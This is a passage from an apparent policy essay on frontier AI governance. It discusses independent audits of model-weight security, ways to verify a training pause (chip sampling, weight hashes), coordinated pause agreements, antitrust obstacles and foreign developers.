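A company can pass such tests by luck. If each serious attempt had a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about 60% of the time. The testers also have to be as capable as the attackers the company is worried about. A commercial firm may be able to test for SL3, but only people with an intelligence agency's skills and tools could give much assurance about SL4 or SL5. That probably means government hackers, as Nevo proposed.

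No current rule guarantees an audit like this. The EU Code calls for regular outside security reviews only if a company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. The Accord calls for outside auditors regardless of the company's expertise, but doesn't require them to examine weight security. Adding weight security to the standards due in January would close much of this gap without a new law. But the companies would still choose and pay their auditors, who might hesitate to fail a client.

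An auditor could safely publish the date and scope of the audit, the class of attacker considered, whether the company met the standard, and how many serious problems it had yet to fix. Network layouts, unfixed flaws and the settings that trigger alarms should stay secret. Attackers would learn from a failing result that the company was vulnerable, though a capable state may already know. The auditor could inform the board and the government immediately and publish after a fixed delay. The EU Code has a similar rule for independent evaluators who find problems in a model. The company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

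Auditors would also become targets, because their files would describe the company's defences. They would need security nearly as strong as the company's.

### Checking that training has stopped

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop frontier models. To audit a pause, they would first need a precise definition of which kinds of training had to stop.

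Large training runs need many chips, which makes them hard to hide completely. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 29 days on 10% of the chips and 290 days on 1%. An auditor who lost track of 1% of the chips could therefore miss a run of that size during a year-long pause.

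Random checks of a company's chips would help auditors detect violations of a pause. If 1% of the chips were secretly training a model, checking 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Auditors could sample only the chips they knew about, so they would also have to compare the company's list with manufacturers' sales records and the electricity its sites use.

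Reinforcement learning is harder to detect than pretraining because the machines spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers. But unlike serving customers, training changes the weights. The company could calculate a cryptographic hash of its model, a short string that changes if any weight does, and publish it when the pause begins. The auditor could then confirm at intervals that the model in use still produced the same hash. Publishing the hash wouldn't help a thief, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. A matching hash would prove that this copy had not changed, but the auditor would still need the chip checks to rule out training on another copy.

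These methods can't stop researchers from thinking of better ways to train the next model. A company could obey a pause completely and then train a much more capable model when it ended, so the new security would have to be strong enough for that model as well as the existing one.

### Agreements to pause together

No group of leading developers appears to have agreed to stop training at the same time. The Free Press Journal reports that the White House summit followed suggestions from technology leaders that the industry should slow down or risk losing control, but the Accord's commitments concern checks on models and do not include a slowdown. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set AI safety standards, and they could negotiate a slowdown at those meetings.

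Other agreements that autumn were also general. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (10 November 2026) recognises that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The clearest demand for a slowdown came from outside the industry, from Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026).

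Companies could pause simultaneously by each signing an agreement that took effect only when every company on a list had signed, so none would have to pause first. The agreement would state which training had to stop, for how long, and what security each company had to reach before restarting. If an auditor found that one company was still training, the others could resume. That might be enough if each company preferred to pause as long as the others did (an assurance game). If each would rather keep training while the others paused (a prisoner's dilemma), the agreement would also need penalties. If at least one company preferred no pause to a joint one (deadlock), it would refuse to sign.

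Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay better products could look like a cartel. The companies would face much less legal risk if a government ordered the pause or Congress gave them an exemption. They would also need to show convincingly that the pause would end, to counter suspicions of regulatory capture.

### Developers in other countries

American rules can't make a Chinese company stop training in China. European rules apply to foreign companies that sell models in the EU, but a developer that stays out of that market can ignore them. If a pause bound only American companies, foreign competitors could keep training, just as domestic competitors could if one company paused alone.

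This objection is strong against a domestic pause that lasts for years, but weaker against a short one. A rule that bound all the American companies would remove most of the pressure on them to race one another. Their lead over Chinese developers, as Amodei estimates it, is long enough for a pause of several weeks or even a few months, but not for the time it would take to reach SL5.

The objection hardly applies to security requirements, since better protection also helps preserve a lead. A government worried about China could therefore require strong weight security even if it rejected a pause. But if it enforced an SL4 standard immediately, the leading companies could not comply, and the requirement would itself become a pause.
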